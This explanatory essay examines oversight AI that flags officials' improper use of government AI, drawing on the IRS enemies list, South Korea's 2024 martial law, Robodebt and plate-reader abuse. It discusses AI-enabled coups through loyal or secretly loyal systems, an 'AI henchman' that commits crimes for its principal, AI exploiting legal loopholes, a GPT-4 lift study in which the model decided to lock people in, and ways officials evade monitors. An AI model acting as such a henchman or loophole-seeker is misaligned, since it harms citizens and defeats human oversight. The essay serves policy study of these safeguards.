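# Using AI to Monitor Government AI for Improper Use, and the Limits of AI Auditing of Public Institutions

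## Why an AI might be needed to watch a government's AI

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to search records, pick cases for investigation, and prepare or carry out decisions. The officials who direct these systems can misuse them, for instance by using a tax or police database against a political rival. One proposed safeguard is a second AI system that examines what officials ask the first one to do and flags suspicious requests for human reviewers outside the officials' chain of command. As of December 2026, no government appears to run a full system of this kind. The argument for building one starts with how human staff respond to improper orders.

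Suppose an official at a tax agency gives the agency's AI the names of twelve prominent opponents of the government and asks for every irregularity in their returns. The AI has lawful access to the returns and is good at this work, so the official has a list within minutes, without anyone else in the agency having seen the request.

### When people did the work

An order like this once had to pass through other people. On 11 September 1972, for example, John Dean, an aide to President Richard Nixon, gave Johnnie Walters, the commissioner of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), a list of people whom the White House wanted the agency to investigate. According to Tax Notes, Walters told Treasury Secretary George Shultz, who advised him to ignore the list, and Walters gave it to congressional investigators the following year. According to Time's Watergate-era report *More Evidence*, Walters had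 warned Dean that acting on the request would be "disastrous". His predecessor, Randolph Thrower, had also resisted. According to Government Executive (2014), Nixon fired Thrower in 1971 after Thrower asked for a meeting to warn him that White House staff were pressing for audits of anti-war leaders, civil rights activists, journalists and Democratic members of Congress.

Dean complained in a memo that efforts in sensitive areas met "resistance, delay and the threat of derogatory exposure". Staff can respond in all these ways to an order they think improper, but they didn't always do so. Dean told Nixon about a man inside the IRS who had passed him material outside official channels, and Time reports that the president's aides sometimes got their way in other cases. Still, Tax Notes concludes that the enemies list never produced the harassment its creators wanted. This was partly because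 a 1952 reform had abolished all but one of the agency's political appointments, so the White House had few posts to fill with its own supporters.

Congress later turned some of this conduct into a legal duty. Section 7217 of the Internal Revenue Code, enacted in 1998, forbids the president, the vice president, their staffs and most cabinet-level officials to ask anyone at the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Any IRS officer or employee who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. Failing to report carries the same maximum penalty as making the request, a $5,000 fine and five years in prison. An AI system is not an officer or employee, so if a White House aide could make the request directly to the software, the section's wording would not require anyone to report it. The Tax Policy Center's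 *How Norms and Laws Might Further Limit Executive Branch Influence Over Investigations* lists at least five safeguards against political interference in IRS investigations, including professional leadership, social norms and the reporting duty. Most of them depend on someone in the agency noticing the request.

The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2026) argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that the executive branch's workforce is a significant part of what restrains it. Soldiers and civil servants have different values and interests from the president's, and they owe an independent duty to the law and the Constitution. They also lack many of the president's legal protections, so carrying out an unlawful order puts them at personal legal risk. Together with conscience and concern for their later careers, this gives many of them strong reasons to resist such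 orders.

### South Korea, December 2024

A much larger test of this human check came at 22:27 on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the power to revoke it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, by the legal scholar Yoomin Won (2025), reports that the troops' helicopters needed clearance from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to cross Seoul's airspace. Kim refused three times, including at 22:46, because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. The helicopters arrived 40 minutes late. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, under orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. At the Defense Counterintelligence Command, the legal director and all six of her colleagues objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. At 01:02,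 the assembly called for an end to martial law.

Other officers and soldiers stalled. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) describes a brigade commander who kept the live ammunition himself and told his troops to avoid contact with civilians. Soldiers who had reached the election commission ate instant noodles at a convenience store until the vote was over, according to The Korea Times (2024). Little of this looked like open defiance. Kim, for example, asked what an airspace controller would ask about any unexplained flight, and waited for an answer.

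Asia News Network's *Who do the soldiers stand for?* argues that the assembly could not have voted if the helicopters had arrived 40 minutes earlier and the troops had crossed the bridge and quickly tried to drag out the lawmakers. That is a counterfactual, and the soldiers were not the only obstacle. Just Security notes that lawmakers and citizens barricaded the entrances. The same Asia News Network commentary observes that the generals, unlike the field commanders, tried to carry out most of the illegal orders. Won credits the national police chief with refusing to help arrest lawmakers, but Newsday reported that the Constitutional Court removed him from office for carrying out other orders he knew were unlawful. That night, it was enough that the check on illegal orders held lower in the hierarchy, although it failed at the top.

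The courts have since sided with the officers who held back. A trial court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment in February 2026, and in November the Supreme Court ruled in a former prime minister's case that the declaration of martial law was unconstitutional and illegal, according to Anews' *South Korea’s top court overturns ex-Premier Han’s 15-year prison sentence* (2026). A ruling on Yoon's appeal is due on 26 January 2027.

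One reasonable objection to relying on stories like these is that an elected government is entitled to have its lawful instructions carried out, and a civil servant who stalls may be blocking a policy that people voted for. Nixon's circle made this argument about the IRS, which Dean described as a bureaucracy that Democrats controlled. South Korea is now having a similar debate. Its military service law requires soldiers to obey their superiors' orders, and the Defense Ministry is considering a procedure for objecting to orders of doubtful legality and, in certain cases, refusing them. Hwang (2026) reports in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* that opposition lawmakers fear soldiers would abuse the procedure and disrupt the chain of command. The objection doesn't show that the human check is worthless, but it does show that friction isn't worth preserving for its own sake,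 because it slows good orders along with bad ones. Any replacement should target improper orders specifically, although people will dispute which orders those are.

### What obedient software would change

O'Keefe worries that AI could do the work of these people without any of their reasons to refuse. Unless the law requires otherwise, a government could order systems built for unwavering obedience. Such systems would have no fear of prosecution, no reputation to protect after leaving government and no crises of conscience. They could also act together very quickly and hide what they had done. O'Keefe adds that a wicked human employee can do only so much damage, whereas a single AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

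Much of the protection against an improper government operation comes from needing many different people to carry it out, even when each of them is fairly compliant. Suppose an operation needs twenty people, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty go along is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 per cent, which leaves a 64 per cent chance that at least one does not. If twenty copies of one AI system replace them, all respond alike, and the system as a whole has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the planner's risk drops to 5 per cent. The figures are invented, and real people are not independent (soldiers watch what other soldiers do), but twenty different people are still more likely to include one who refuses than twenty copies that respond alike.

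Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, takes this argument to its extreme in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Even dictators rely on other people, and the paper identifies three ways AI could remove that dependence. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems openly loyal to them alone, someone could build systems with secret loyalties, or a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities to themselves. The tax agency case is a milder version of the first. Cheap AI labour would also let a government use legal powers it has always had but never had the staff to exercise, and enforce laws selectively against its opponents.

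Forethought does not expect governments to end up with slavishly loyal systems by default, because deployments in the state and the military will attract scrutiny. But it worries that leaders have an incentive to push for loyalty, that crises weaken scrutiny, and that it is hard to specify what a system should do when a head of state and the law conflict. The coup scenarios also assume AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, and those that rely on openly or secretly loyal systems require key institutions, such as the government or the military, to have deployed them. Misusing a tax database requires only a capable search system, access to the returns and one willing official.

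US agencies already use AI on a large scale. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that they listed 3,611 uses in the government's 2025 AI inventory, updated on 13 April 2026. Of these, 445, or about one in eight, are labelled "high-impact", meaning they can seriously affect people's rights or safety. Each entry is a whole application, so the inventory doesn't show how many individual requests officials make. Most of those requests may be routine. A survey of 185 officials that GovAI published in October 2026 found that most used AI daily for routine tasks, and that distrust of its accuracy and security was holding back wider adoption. AI has not yet replaced government staff on a large scale, but Caputo points out that the federal government is cutting its expert workforce, and reclassifying career officials so that it can dismiss them at will, while it adopts AI.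 Both the staffing changes and the adoption of AI weaken the check that career officials provide on the government.

### How the arrangement would work

A *government AI* is an AI system that does work for a public body, such as searching records or choosing cases. An *oversight AI* is a separate system that examines a government AI's instructions and actions and reports suspected improper use. *Improper use* covers use that breaks the law, exceeds the user's authority, or serves a purpose that authority was not given for.

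In the tax case, the official's instruction to list the irregularities is the *request*. Another computer system acting for an official can also make a request. The agency's system stores the request in a *log*, along with the official's identity, the time, the stated reason and the tax returns that the government AI opened. The oversight AI reads the log entry and might put a *flag* on the request because all twelve names belong to opposition politicians, or because the official doesn't work on individual audits. A flag marks a request, or a pattern of requests, as suspicious. It is not a finding of wrongdoing, and there may be an innocent explanation, such as a fraud case in which the twelve shared an accountant.

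The purpose of *human review* is to find that out. The reviewer must have the information, time and authority to stop or reverse the action, so a clerk who sees only the flag and can only forward it does not qualify. If the reviewer concludes that the request was improper, a remedy has to follow, such as blocking further searches, destroying the list, or referring the official for discipline or prosecution. Here the official had the list within minutes, so unless the system holds the request back, the review comes after the harm has begun.

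An alternative to monitoring is to build a government AI that refuses improper requests itself. O'Keefe and others have proposed such "law-following" AI, and it might work well in the tax case, where the system would decline and the official would get nothing. But if the system only refuses, nobody else learns that the official tried, and the official can rephrase the request or split it into several innocent-looking ones. O'Keefe also concedes that a clever system that only follows the law can still exploit gaps in it. Because some misuse closely resembles legitimate activity or becomes visible only over many sessions, Forethought's 2025 report recommends supplementing refusals and real-time monitoring with logging and later review that draws on information about each user's role and duties.

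Monitoring a government's AI for improper use also differs from testing it before deployment. Testers can check whether a tax AI reads returns accurately and how it responds to the improper requests they think of, but they cannot know what a particular official will later ask it. Much of what people call AI auditing concerns the model's own faults. Alan Shark, in Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI*, describes systems that probe other systems for bias, or for performance that worsens as data change. A tax AI could pass all these tests and still produce an accurate, unbiased list of irregularities for an official who had no legitimate reason to request it.

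### The overseers that already exist

An oversight AI would have to report to someone, and democracies already have bodies that investigate governments. Inspectors general audit and investigate the US government departments they work in, and report to both Congress and the department's head. Legislative auditors, such as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), examine agencies' spending and programmes for the legislature. When someone brings a case, courts rule on whether officials acted legally. Legislative committees can demand documents and question officials in public or in closed session. Privacy boards, such as the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, review how certain security programmes affect privacy and civil liberties. The press publishes information from documents and insiders.

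These bodies do some routine checking, but much of what they learn about misconduct comes from insiders. Congress obtained the enemies list because Walters handed it over. The duty to report in section 7217 also relies on an employee telling the inspector general. An agency that gives the work to an obedient AI therefore loses someone who might have refused to do it or reported it, and the overseers may never learn that there was anything to investigate. The company that supplies the AI is not well placed to tell them either, because government contracts often require the supplier to keep no copy of the data, as Forethought's 2026 post *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out.

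### The proposal to flag automatically

That post contains the clearest version of the idea. Forethought proposes comprehensive logging of the government's use of AI, with the logs designated as federal records, and "automated flagging of suspicious AI behavior to oversight bodies". These bodies would ideally be similar to congressional committees or the FISA courts, which rule on foreign-intelligence surveillance in the United States. Forethought also proposes giving the GAO more capacity to audit AI in national security and better protecting whistleblowers who go to Congress.

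Its reason is that AI, for all its speed, is "in principle much more auditable than humans". Many AI systems write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and their work automatically creates records that other AI systems can search for signs of trouble. Dean could hand over a list in a meeting and rely on the other person's silence, but typing the same list into a government AI would leave a log entry, provided that someone had required the log and the official could not delete it. Caputo makes a related point about oversight in general. Courts and legislatures have always lacked the expert hours to work through what agencies produce, and AI could let them search large bodies of records at much lower cost. But Caputo is mainly interested in whether agencies reason well, and an official who hides a motive poses a different problem.

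Forethought's flagging proposal is a brief item in a long list of policy ideas, with no design and no estimate of how often the flags would be wrong. It also refers to suspicious behaviour by the AI. In the tax case, the AI behaved normally when it answered the question, and the problem was the person who asked it.

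## What counts as improper use

A request for a tax AI to falsify a return is wrong whoever makes it, but a request to open a politician's return may be routine work or persecution, and the wording could be identical in both cases. A useful definition of improper use therefore has to specify both what an overseer should object to and where to look for the evidence.

### Four kinds

An *unlawful request* is a request for something the law forbids regardless of who asks or why. To recognise one, an overseer has to know the law and the facts. The request often supplies the facts, but an official can falsify them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a prison warden who wants to punish a prisoner for disrespecting a guard. She forges a note from the prison physician telling the pharmacist to withhold the man's medicine, and he suffers permanent damage to his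 eyesight. The US Constitution forbids prison officials to ignore a prisoner's serious medical needs. But the note would look like an ordinary medical instruction to a pharmacy AI, and an overseer would learn the truth only by asking the physician.

An *unauthorised request* would be proper if the right person made it. A tax auditor may open the tax returns in her own cases but not her neighbour's return. The overseer has to know who sent the request, what her job is, which cases she is working on and what powers her superiors have given her. Exceeding one's authority is often illegal too, so the two kinds overlap, but they are worth separating because the evidence is in different places. An overseer can find the tax auditor's offence only by comparing the request with staff and case records.

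A *request with a forbidden purpose* is lawful on its face and comes from an official with the authority to make it, but the official makes it for a reason the law does not allow. For example, an audit manager might order an audit of a restaurant because its owner funds the opposition. Another manager could properly send the same order after noticing odd cash receipts, so the overseer needs evidence of motive, such as a message from a minister's office, a stated reason that turns out to be false, or a failure to audit similar restaurants.

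A *harmful pattern* is a set of requests that an overseer would approve individually but that together amount to persecution, or weaken the institutions that restrain the government. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, gives the example of a leader who turns a regulatory agency against political opponents while appearing to comply with the law. If the agency reviews its decisions with a language model, the model can produce plausible justifications in bulk, and officials can revise each submission until it satisfies the criteria. To recognise such a pattern, an overseer would have to see many requests together, probably over months and perhaps from several agencies, and understand their combined effect.

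Officials who use audits to persecute someone usually make a series of requests, and the pattern of those requests is the evidence of their forbidden purpose. Erosion of checks on government is harder to classify. A government might move an audit office's best staff elsewhere, shorten the deadline for appeals and narrow a tribunal's jurisdiction, with a respectable reason for each step. A court might find every step lawful, and the officials who prepared them might believe the reasons. Calling the result improper is then partly a political judgement, so an oversight AI should only report the sequence to people entitled to make that judgement.

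### Why more rules leave a contested area

Peterson divides everything an executive might do into clearly permissible actions, clearly impermissible actions and contested ones. A review procedure, in contrast, gives only two results: an action passes, or it is flagged for delay, revision or blocking. Every contested action has to land on one side or the other, although nobody has settled whether it is lawful. A pass is therefore only a screening judgement, and a court may later disagree with it. (Peterson builds a formal model on this division to show how officials could learn to stay on the passing side.)

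Writing more rules would not eliminate the contested cases. Peterson accepts that detailed rules can clarify the law and leave officials less room for manoeuvre. But legislators write rules before they see the cases, and better drafting cannot settle the disputes that come from conflicting values or changing interpretations.

New rules also create borderline cases. Suppose a legislature forbids anyone to search a candidate's tax records in the 90 days before an election without a judge's approval. That settles many cases, but it leaves open whether a politician who is expected to run but has not yet declared is a candidate, and whether the rule covers her husband's business. A search 91 days before the election now complies with the rule, which makes it easier to defend even if the motive is the same. The legislature can answer these questions with further rules, but each of those will have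 borderline cases too.

AI systems face this difficulty too, however carefully they read a rule. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models are more likely to disagree about whether someone has complied with a rule when the rule is ambiguous. In one example, the researchers had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, control a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which tell robots to protect humans and obey them. A couple in the lift mentioned a government order that everyone stay indoors and not leave their current location, and GPT-4 concluded that it should lock them in for their safety. The researchers propose refining ambiguous rules repeatedly and telling the model which method of interpretation to use. These proposals borrow from how legal systems handle vague statutes, and they require someone to choose the refinement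 or the method.

### The case for law-following AI

Law-following AI, mentioned in the previous section, is the most developed proposal for preventing improper use at the source. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially in government, should be loyal to the people who instruct them only within the law. Some of the argument's premises are stronger than others.

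O'Keefe and colleagues predict that AI agents will eventually be able to do anything a human expert can do at a computer, including a great many crimes. In one scenario, set in 2032, a president orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election rival, and they hack the rival's self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. O'Keefe and colleagues call an agent that would do this an "AI henchman". It avoids crime only when getting caught would hurt its principal (the person it works for) more than the crime would help.

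They then argue that punishment after the fact restrains such agents poorly, especially in government, because software does not fear prison or lawsuits as officials do. In the prison example, the prisoner could sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state would probably pay the damages on her behalf. If an AI warden gave the same order, he would get nothing, because the AI is not a "person" under the statute, the state is itself immune in the example and has no liable official to pay for, and the medical staff were deceived. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that few participants at the August 2025 workshop of more than forty scholars disputed that liability will deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials.

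The next premise is that the law has never demanded unlimited obedience from anyone who acts for someone else. The duty of an employee or other agent to obey covers only lawful instructions. States grant corporate charters only for lawful purposes, and various laws bar convicted people from certain government jobs. It would be strange if an official could get more obedience by replacing a clerk with software, and anyone who rejects law-following AI altogether would have to explain why the official should be able to.

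The proposal also requires AI to be good at legal reasoning. In 2025, *Law-Following AI* found only mixed evidence of this. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. The workshop report notes, however, that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in law school exams in spring 2025, whereas GPT-3.5 had earned no better than a B in 2022. Newer models have since overtaken o3. Lack of legal skill is becoming a weak objection to the proposal, although skill does not help much where good lawyers disagree.

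The last premise is about legitimacy. A developer could train a government's AI to refuse whatever the developer considers unethical, but voters did not choose the developer. Laws come from elected legislatures and a known set of texts, and courts can settle disputes about what they mean. From these premises, O'Keefe and colleagues conclude that a government should have to demonstrate that an AI agent follows the law before deploying it in a role where lawless action would threaten life, liberty or the rule of law. They do not want perfect obedience to every law and would let an agent take some actions that might turn out to be illegal.

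Even if every premise is right, developers do not yet know how to guarantee that an AI will keep to the constraints they train into it, as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge. That is one reason to want a separate overseer even for a system designed to follow the law.

### Objections to law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which laws should count, though they care much more about murder and the Constitution than about jaywalking. An AI that followed every law strictly could also change what the laws do in practice. People resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support, and strictly applying a rule that regulators seldom enforce might have effects its drafters never intended. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) similarly warns that perfect enforcement may become feasible and still be socially undesirable. In an autocracy, strict compliance could mean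 reporting dissidents. A requirement limited to laws that restrain officials, such as those on searches and detention, would avoid much of this trouble in a democracy, but it would not help where a ruler can repeal those laws.

Someone also has to interpret the laws on the list. If the AI relies on its own reading, it might reach conclusions that no court would accept and act on them across a whole government. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. The prediction would also have to ignore improper influences, such as a judge who is easy to bribe or a president who is likely to issue a pardon. If every government AI followed the latest ruling, a single trial judge's mistake could change the conduct of all of them, so *Law-Following AI* suggests giving such disputes to a panel of judges drawn at random from around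 the country. The question of who decides what is lawful has already come up in the dispute over contracts that let the US military put AI to "any lawful use".

The problem is harder when the executive's own lawyers have approved the act. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and usually delegates this power to the attorney general, who delegates it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. If a government AI must accept these opinions, a president who wants to do something illegal needs only a compliant lawyer. If the AI may reject them, it will sometimes overrule an elected government on a question that reasonable lawyers dispute, and *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether Congress could constitutionally require that. Ignoring government lawyers would also be a mistake, because they sometimes check the executive,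 as they did at South Korea's Defense Counterintelligence Command in 2024.

An oversight AI has an easier task here than a government AI, because it doesn't have to choose between obeying and refusing. It can report that an action depends on a disputed legal opinion, attach the opinion, and leave the decision to a reviewer outside the executive. This works only if the oversight AI can obtain the opinion and the reviewer has the authority to disagree with it.

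Loopholes are a more basic difficulty. A system that pursues its principal's goals and must stay within the law has a strong incentive to look for lawful ways around a restriction. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* uses the term "legal zero-days" for undiscovered flaws in the law, by analogy with those in software. O'Keefe concedes the problem, as the previous section noted, and in the 2026 article he explains why the proposal cannot fix it. Exploiting a loophole is "legal by definition", so a system that perfectly follows the law has no reason to stop. He therefore also wants AI used by the executive to have good "character" for handling grey areas. Since no statute can define that in general, he wants Congress to examine each major system before deployment, much as senators examine a nominee for high office.

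This concession limits what law-following AI can do about contested actions and harmful patterns. A government that weakens its auditors through individually lawful steps may never give the system an order it has to refuse. Forethought suggests a more minimal rule that government AI must not help undermine the constitutional order. That rule targets the right harm, but Forethought acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a given action would violate it.

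A system can also refuse too much. A tax AI that declined every request involving a politician would protect politicians who cheat on their taxes. In war, an autonomous weapon that wrongly refused to engage a lawful target could endanger the soldiers relying on it. The workshop report adds that refusals might discriminate. For example, a system that had learned that men commit more violent crime than women might refuse a man's request and grant the same request from a woman. *Law-Following AI* describes delay in adopting AI as perhaps the most significant objection to requiring proof of lawfulness before deployment, and expresses hope that better-designed requirements can address it. An oversight AI makes the equivalent mistake when it raises an unnecessary flag, which takes up a reviewer's time but need not block the work.

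### Real crimes, chosen politically

The definitions are easier to judge against difficult cases. O'Keefe describes an AI that combines information the government has lawfully collected, including purchased data, public camera footage, intelligence and mortgage applications. It identifies possible crimes, obtains warrants for more information and decides whether to recommend prosecution. Such a system would probably find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed. A malicious government could use it to investigate opponents but not allies.

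Suppose, with invented figures, that close examination would reveal a serious offence by 2 per cent of each party's donors. The government has the system examine 5,000 people who gave money to the opposition and none of the 5,000 who gave to the ruling party. The system correctly identifies 100 offenders, while another 100 go free because the government never had them examined. A law-following AI might find no reason to refuse, since the officials have authority to investigate and the evidence in each case is sound.

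A request can be improper because of its purpose, such as targeting supporters of one political party. The evidence of this is mostly in the searches that officials did not make, so the overseer needs to know whom the system could have examined as well as whom it did. The overseer also needs to know which party those people support, but a government database of citizens' politics would itself be dangerous. Giving the information only to an outside reviewer, and only for a sample of cases, could reduce that danger.

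A lopsided list can have a legitimate explanation, since police investigating fraud in one party's fundraising would naturally look at that party's donors. The overseer would have to check whether the tip that started the investigation was genuine. It can't leave the problem to the courts because, as O'Keefe notes, it is difficult for defendants to win by arguing that prosecutors singled them out. The selection can also happen after the AI has finished. If the system examines both parties' donors evenly and prosecutors then drop the cases against their allies, the overseer will find nothing wrong in the system's requests.

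### An emergency order of doubtful legality

On the night South Korea's president declared martial law, Colonel Kim Moon-sang had to decide whether to let military helicopters into Seoul's airspace. Suppose an AI had been doing his job. Requests to clear flights are routine, and the officers making this one were acting under the president's declaration. The order's legality depended on the legality of that declaration. The Constitutional Court ruled the declaration unlawful, but only four months later, when it removed the president from office.

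At 22:46 that evening, the order was one of Peterson's contested actions, at least for a system that knew only what Kim knew. A law-following AI would have had to predict a court's decision within minutes and without most of the facts. If it had refused only when certain that the order was illegal, the helicopters would have flown on time.

An overseer could still have noticed that nobody would explain the purpose of the flight, and that troops were heading for the one body with the power to revoke martial law. Kim could tell the first from the conversation, but recognizing the second required knowing the destination and something about the constitution. Neither proves that the order was illegal, but together they are a good reason to get a quick decision from someone outside the president's chain of command. However, if armed attackers had been inside the assembly, a 40-minute delay might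 have led to deaths. For emergency orders, the definition should therefore allow an overseer to treat an action as doubtful without declaring it improper, though how useful this is depends on how fast a person can respond.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a different test, because most of its operators were following the rules they had been given. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used automated calculations to claim that welfare recipients had been overpaid. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The calculations were simple arithmetic and did not need modern AI.

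Welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The scheme spread these earnings evenly over the fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while claiming benefits in the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight for which she reported no income, and to owe money.

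The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, investigated how this happened. Its report found that the scheme's results were inaccurate and that its method of calculating people's income broke the Social Security Act, according to the summary in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). In 2020, the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging.

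An oversight AI that checked each decision only against the programme's own rules would have passed almost all of them. The staff had authority to raise debts, recovering overpayments is a legitimate purpose, and no pattern of political targeting would have appeared. But an overseer that compared even one averaged debt with the Act could have found that these requests were unlawful, although official approval made them look proper. The overseer therefore has to check decisions against the statute too, since an agency can write an illegal instruction into its manual and apply it consistently.

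The Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that government lawyers advised the Department of Social Services in November 2014, before the scheme began, that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Commission found no evidence that this advice reached the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme. According to SBS, that department asked for legal advice three times in 2015 but never explicitly asked whether averaging was lawful. InDaily's *Govt robodebt legal advice 'lame, unconvincing'* (2023) reports that Holmes called later departmental advice on averaging "about as lame as you can get". An AI that deferred to whichever legal opinion its agency supplied would have offered no protection in this case.

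Officials also misled the people who were supposed to check them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that one senior official, Serena Wilson, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, during a 2017 investigation of the scheme. In March 2026, the Commission also announced its finding that another, Mark Withnell, had misled officers preparing a 2015 submission to Cabinet. It referred neither for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the scheme continued despite numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. An overseer that read those decisions would not have had to rely on the departments' account.

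Several of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations would make this knowledge available to an overseer. Every new policy proposal would have to state whether it needs a change in the law and include any legal advice on that question. Tribunals would publish first-instance decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and agencies would let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. The Commission also recommended that the government consider a body to audit the technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability of automated decision-making. That list omits lawfulness, although Robodebt's central failure was that it was unlawful. Australia has been slow to act on automated decisions. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news report from November 2026, notes that the government had given no date for a draft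 framework and that a bill introduced by the MP Kate Chaney in September was still before the House of Representatives.

### What a single request can reveal

An overseer can recognise many unlawful requests one at a time if the facts in them are true and it checks them against the law. It could have recognised Robodebt as unlawful from one averaged debt and the Act. To detect the forged prison note, it would also have had to contact the physician. An overseer can usually recognise unauthorised requests one at a time as well, if it can see current records of each official's role and cases.

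A single request seldom reveals a forbidden purpose unless the official states it. A series of requests can show that such a purpose is likely, particularly when the overseer can compare the people the official selected with similar people the official did not. Ruling out an innocent explanation usually requires information that the requests don't contain, such as whether a tip was real or who called the official beforehand.

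Harmful patterns are never visible in a single request. Persecution may become visible when an overseer compares many requests. Detecting a gradual erosion of checks on power also requires knowing how the weakened institutions work and what else the government is doing to them, and much of that information will never pass through a government AI.

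## How an oversight AI flags a suspicious request

An oversight AI can flag a request that breaks a fixed rule, that departs from what the user or office normally does, or that a language model identifies as conflicting with written policy. A sensible design would probably combine these methods, since one may catch an official who evades another.

### What the overseer needs to know

In the tax case, the oversight AI would need the request, the official's identity and the list of returns opened. It would also need to know what authority the official cited, such as a case number or a superior's approval, which tools the government AI used, and what result it produced. The text of the request alone can mislead. "Refresh the risk list" sounds routine, but the opened returns might belong to twelve opposition politicians, and the record of tools might show that the AI emailed the result to a private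 address.

The official writes the request and the stated reason, and can lie in both. The login, the time and the list of opened files come from the computers and are harder to fake. Much of an overseer's work is therefore comparing what the official wrote with what the computers recorded.

The closest system in use monitors police officers. Flock Safety, a company in Atlanta, runs more than 120,000 roadside cameras that photograph passing number plates. *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool*, a Washington Post investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, explains that officers can enter a plate number and see where the cameras recorded the car, without a warrant. According to a company release in WBOC's *Flock’s Audit Assistance Surfaces License Plate Reader Misuse in Albany, Georgia*, each search creates a record of who ran it, when, what they searched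 for and, where applicable, the related case. These officers are using a search tool rather than instructing an AI agent, but the overseer's problem is similar because someone with lawful access may have a forbidden purpose. The record can show that an officer looked up one car 400 times, but someone has to consult other files to learn whether the car belonged to a suspect or to the officer's former wife.

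### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a condition that people write in advance and software applies the same way every time. The tax agency might flag any request that lacks a case number, opens more than ten returns, or opens the return of anyone on a list of legislators and candidates. The request about the twelve opponents would break the ten-return limit and probably the other two rules.

An agency can publish such rules, predict what they will flag, and tell an official which one a request broke. An official can't evade them with clever wording, because the software only counts. Rules are particularly good at catching unauthorised requests. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (2026) reports that Georgia investigators accuse a man of using a sheriff's office's Flock system more than 60 times in three weeks, after he had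 left for another agency. A rule that compared each login with the current staff list would have flagged his first login.

Rules fail when they depend only on information the official can make up. Flock announced in June 2025 that a new tool would block searches for impermissible purposes, such as abortion-related searches in states that prohibit sharing reproductive healthcare data. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) says officers soon found that the system would accept "investigation" or even "hehehe" as a reason. The company then made officers pick an offence from a list before every search, which Flock says records the purpose more consistently. But officers can still pick a false offence. In Haines City, Florida, investigators allege that an officer searched for his estranged wife's car more than 700 times, giving reasons such as "Drugs/Narcotics", according to FOX 13 News'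 *Flock adds new guardrails*.

Many officers entered vague or meaningless reasons instead of inventing an offence. In Norfolk, Virginia, three entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 automated licence-plate reader (ALPR) searches over two years, and one officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). The Wisconsin Examiner found an officer who had run nearly 400 searches with a full stop as the only reason. His department gave him extra training after the newspaper asked about it.

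A stronger rule checks the entry against a record that the official doesn't control. It checks that the case exists, that the officer is assigned to it and that the plate appears in the file, not just that the case-number field is filled in. This would also catch some officers who reuse a genuine case number for an unauthorised search, a risk the digital-rights group EFF warned about. Even an unchecked case number has some value, because an investigator can later prove it false, whereas "inv" is too vague to disprove.

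The tax official could get around the agency's rules with a little planning. He could cite a real fraud inquiry, cut his request to ten names, and replace the politicians with their spouses and donors, who are not on any list.

### Departures from the normal pattern

Software can also learn what is usual and flag activity that differs from it. It might record how many returns each employee opens in a day, at what hours, for which kinds of taxpayer, and how often the employee reopens the same return. It then measures how far new activity is from the average. Suppose an auditor opens an average of 30 returns a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of five. A day with 60 returns is six standard deviations above the average, so the system would flag it.

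Whether the system flags a request for the twelve opponents' returns depends on who makes it. A policy official who has never opened an individual return would stand out immediately. For the auditor, twelve returns are less than half a day's work, so the number would not look unusual. The system can detect unusual behavior only in the features its designers chose to measure, so it would flag the auditor only if it also measured something like the share of politicians among the people searched.

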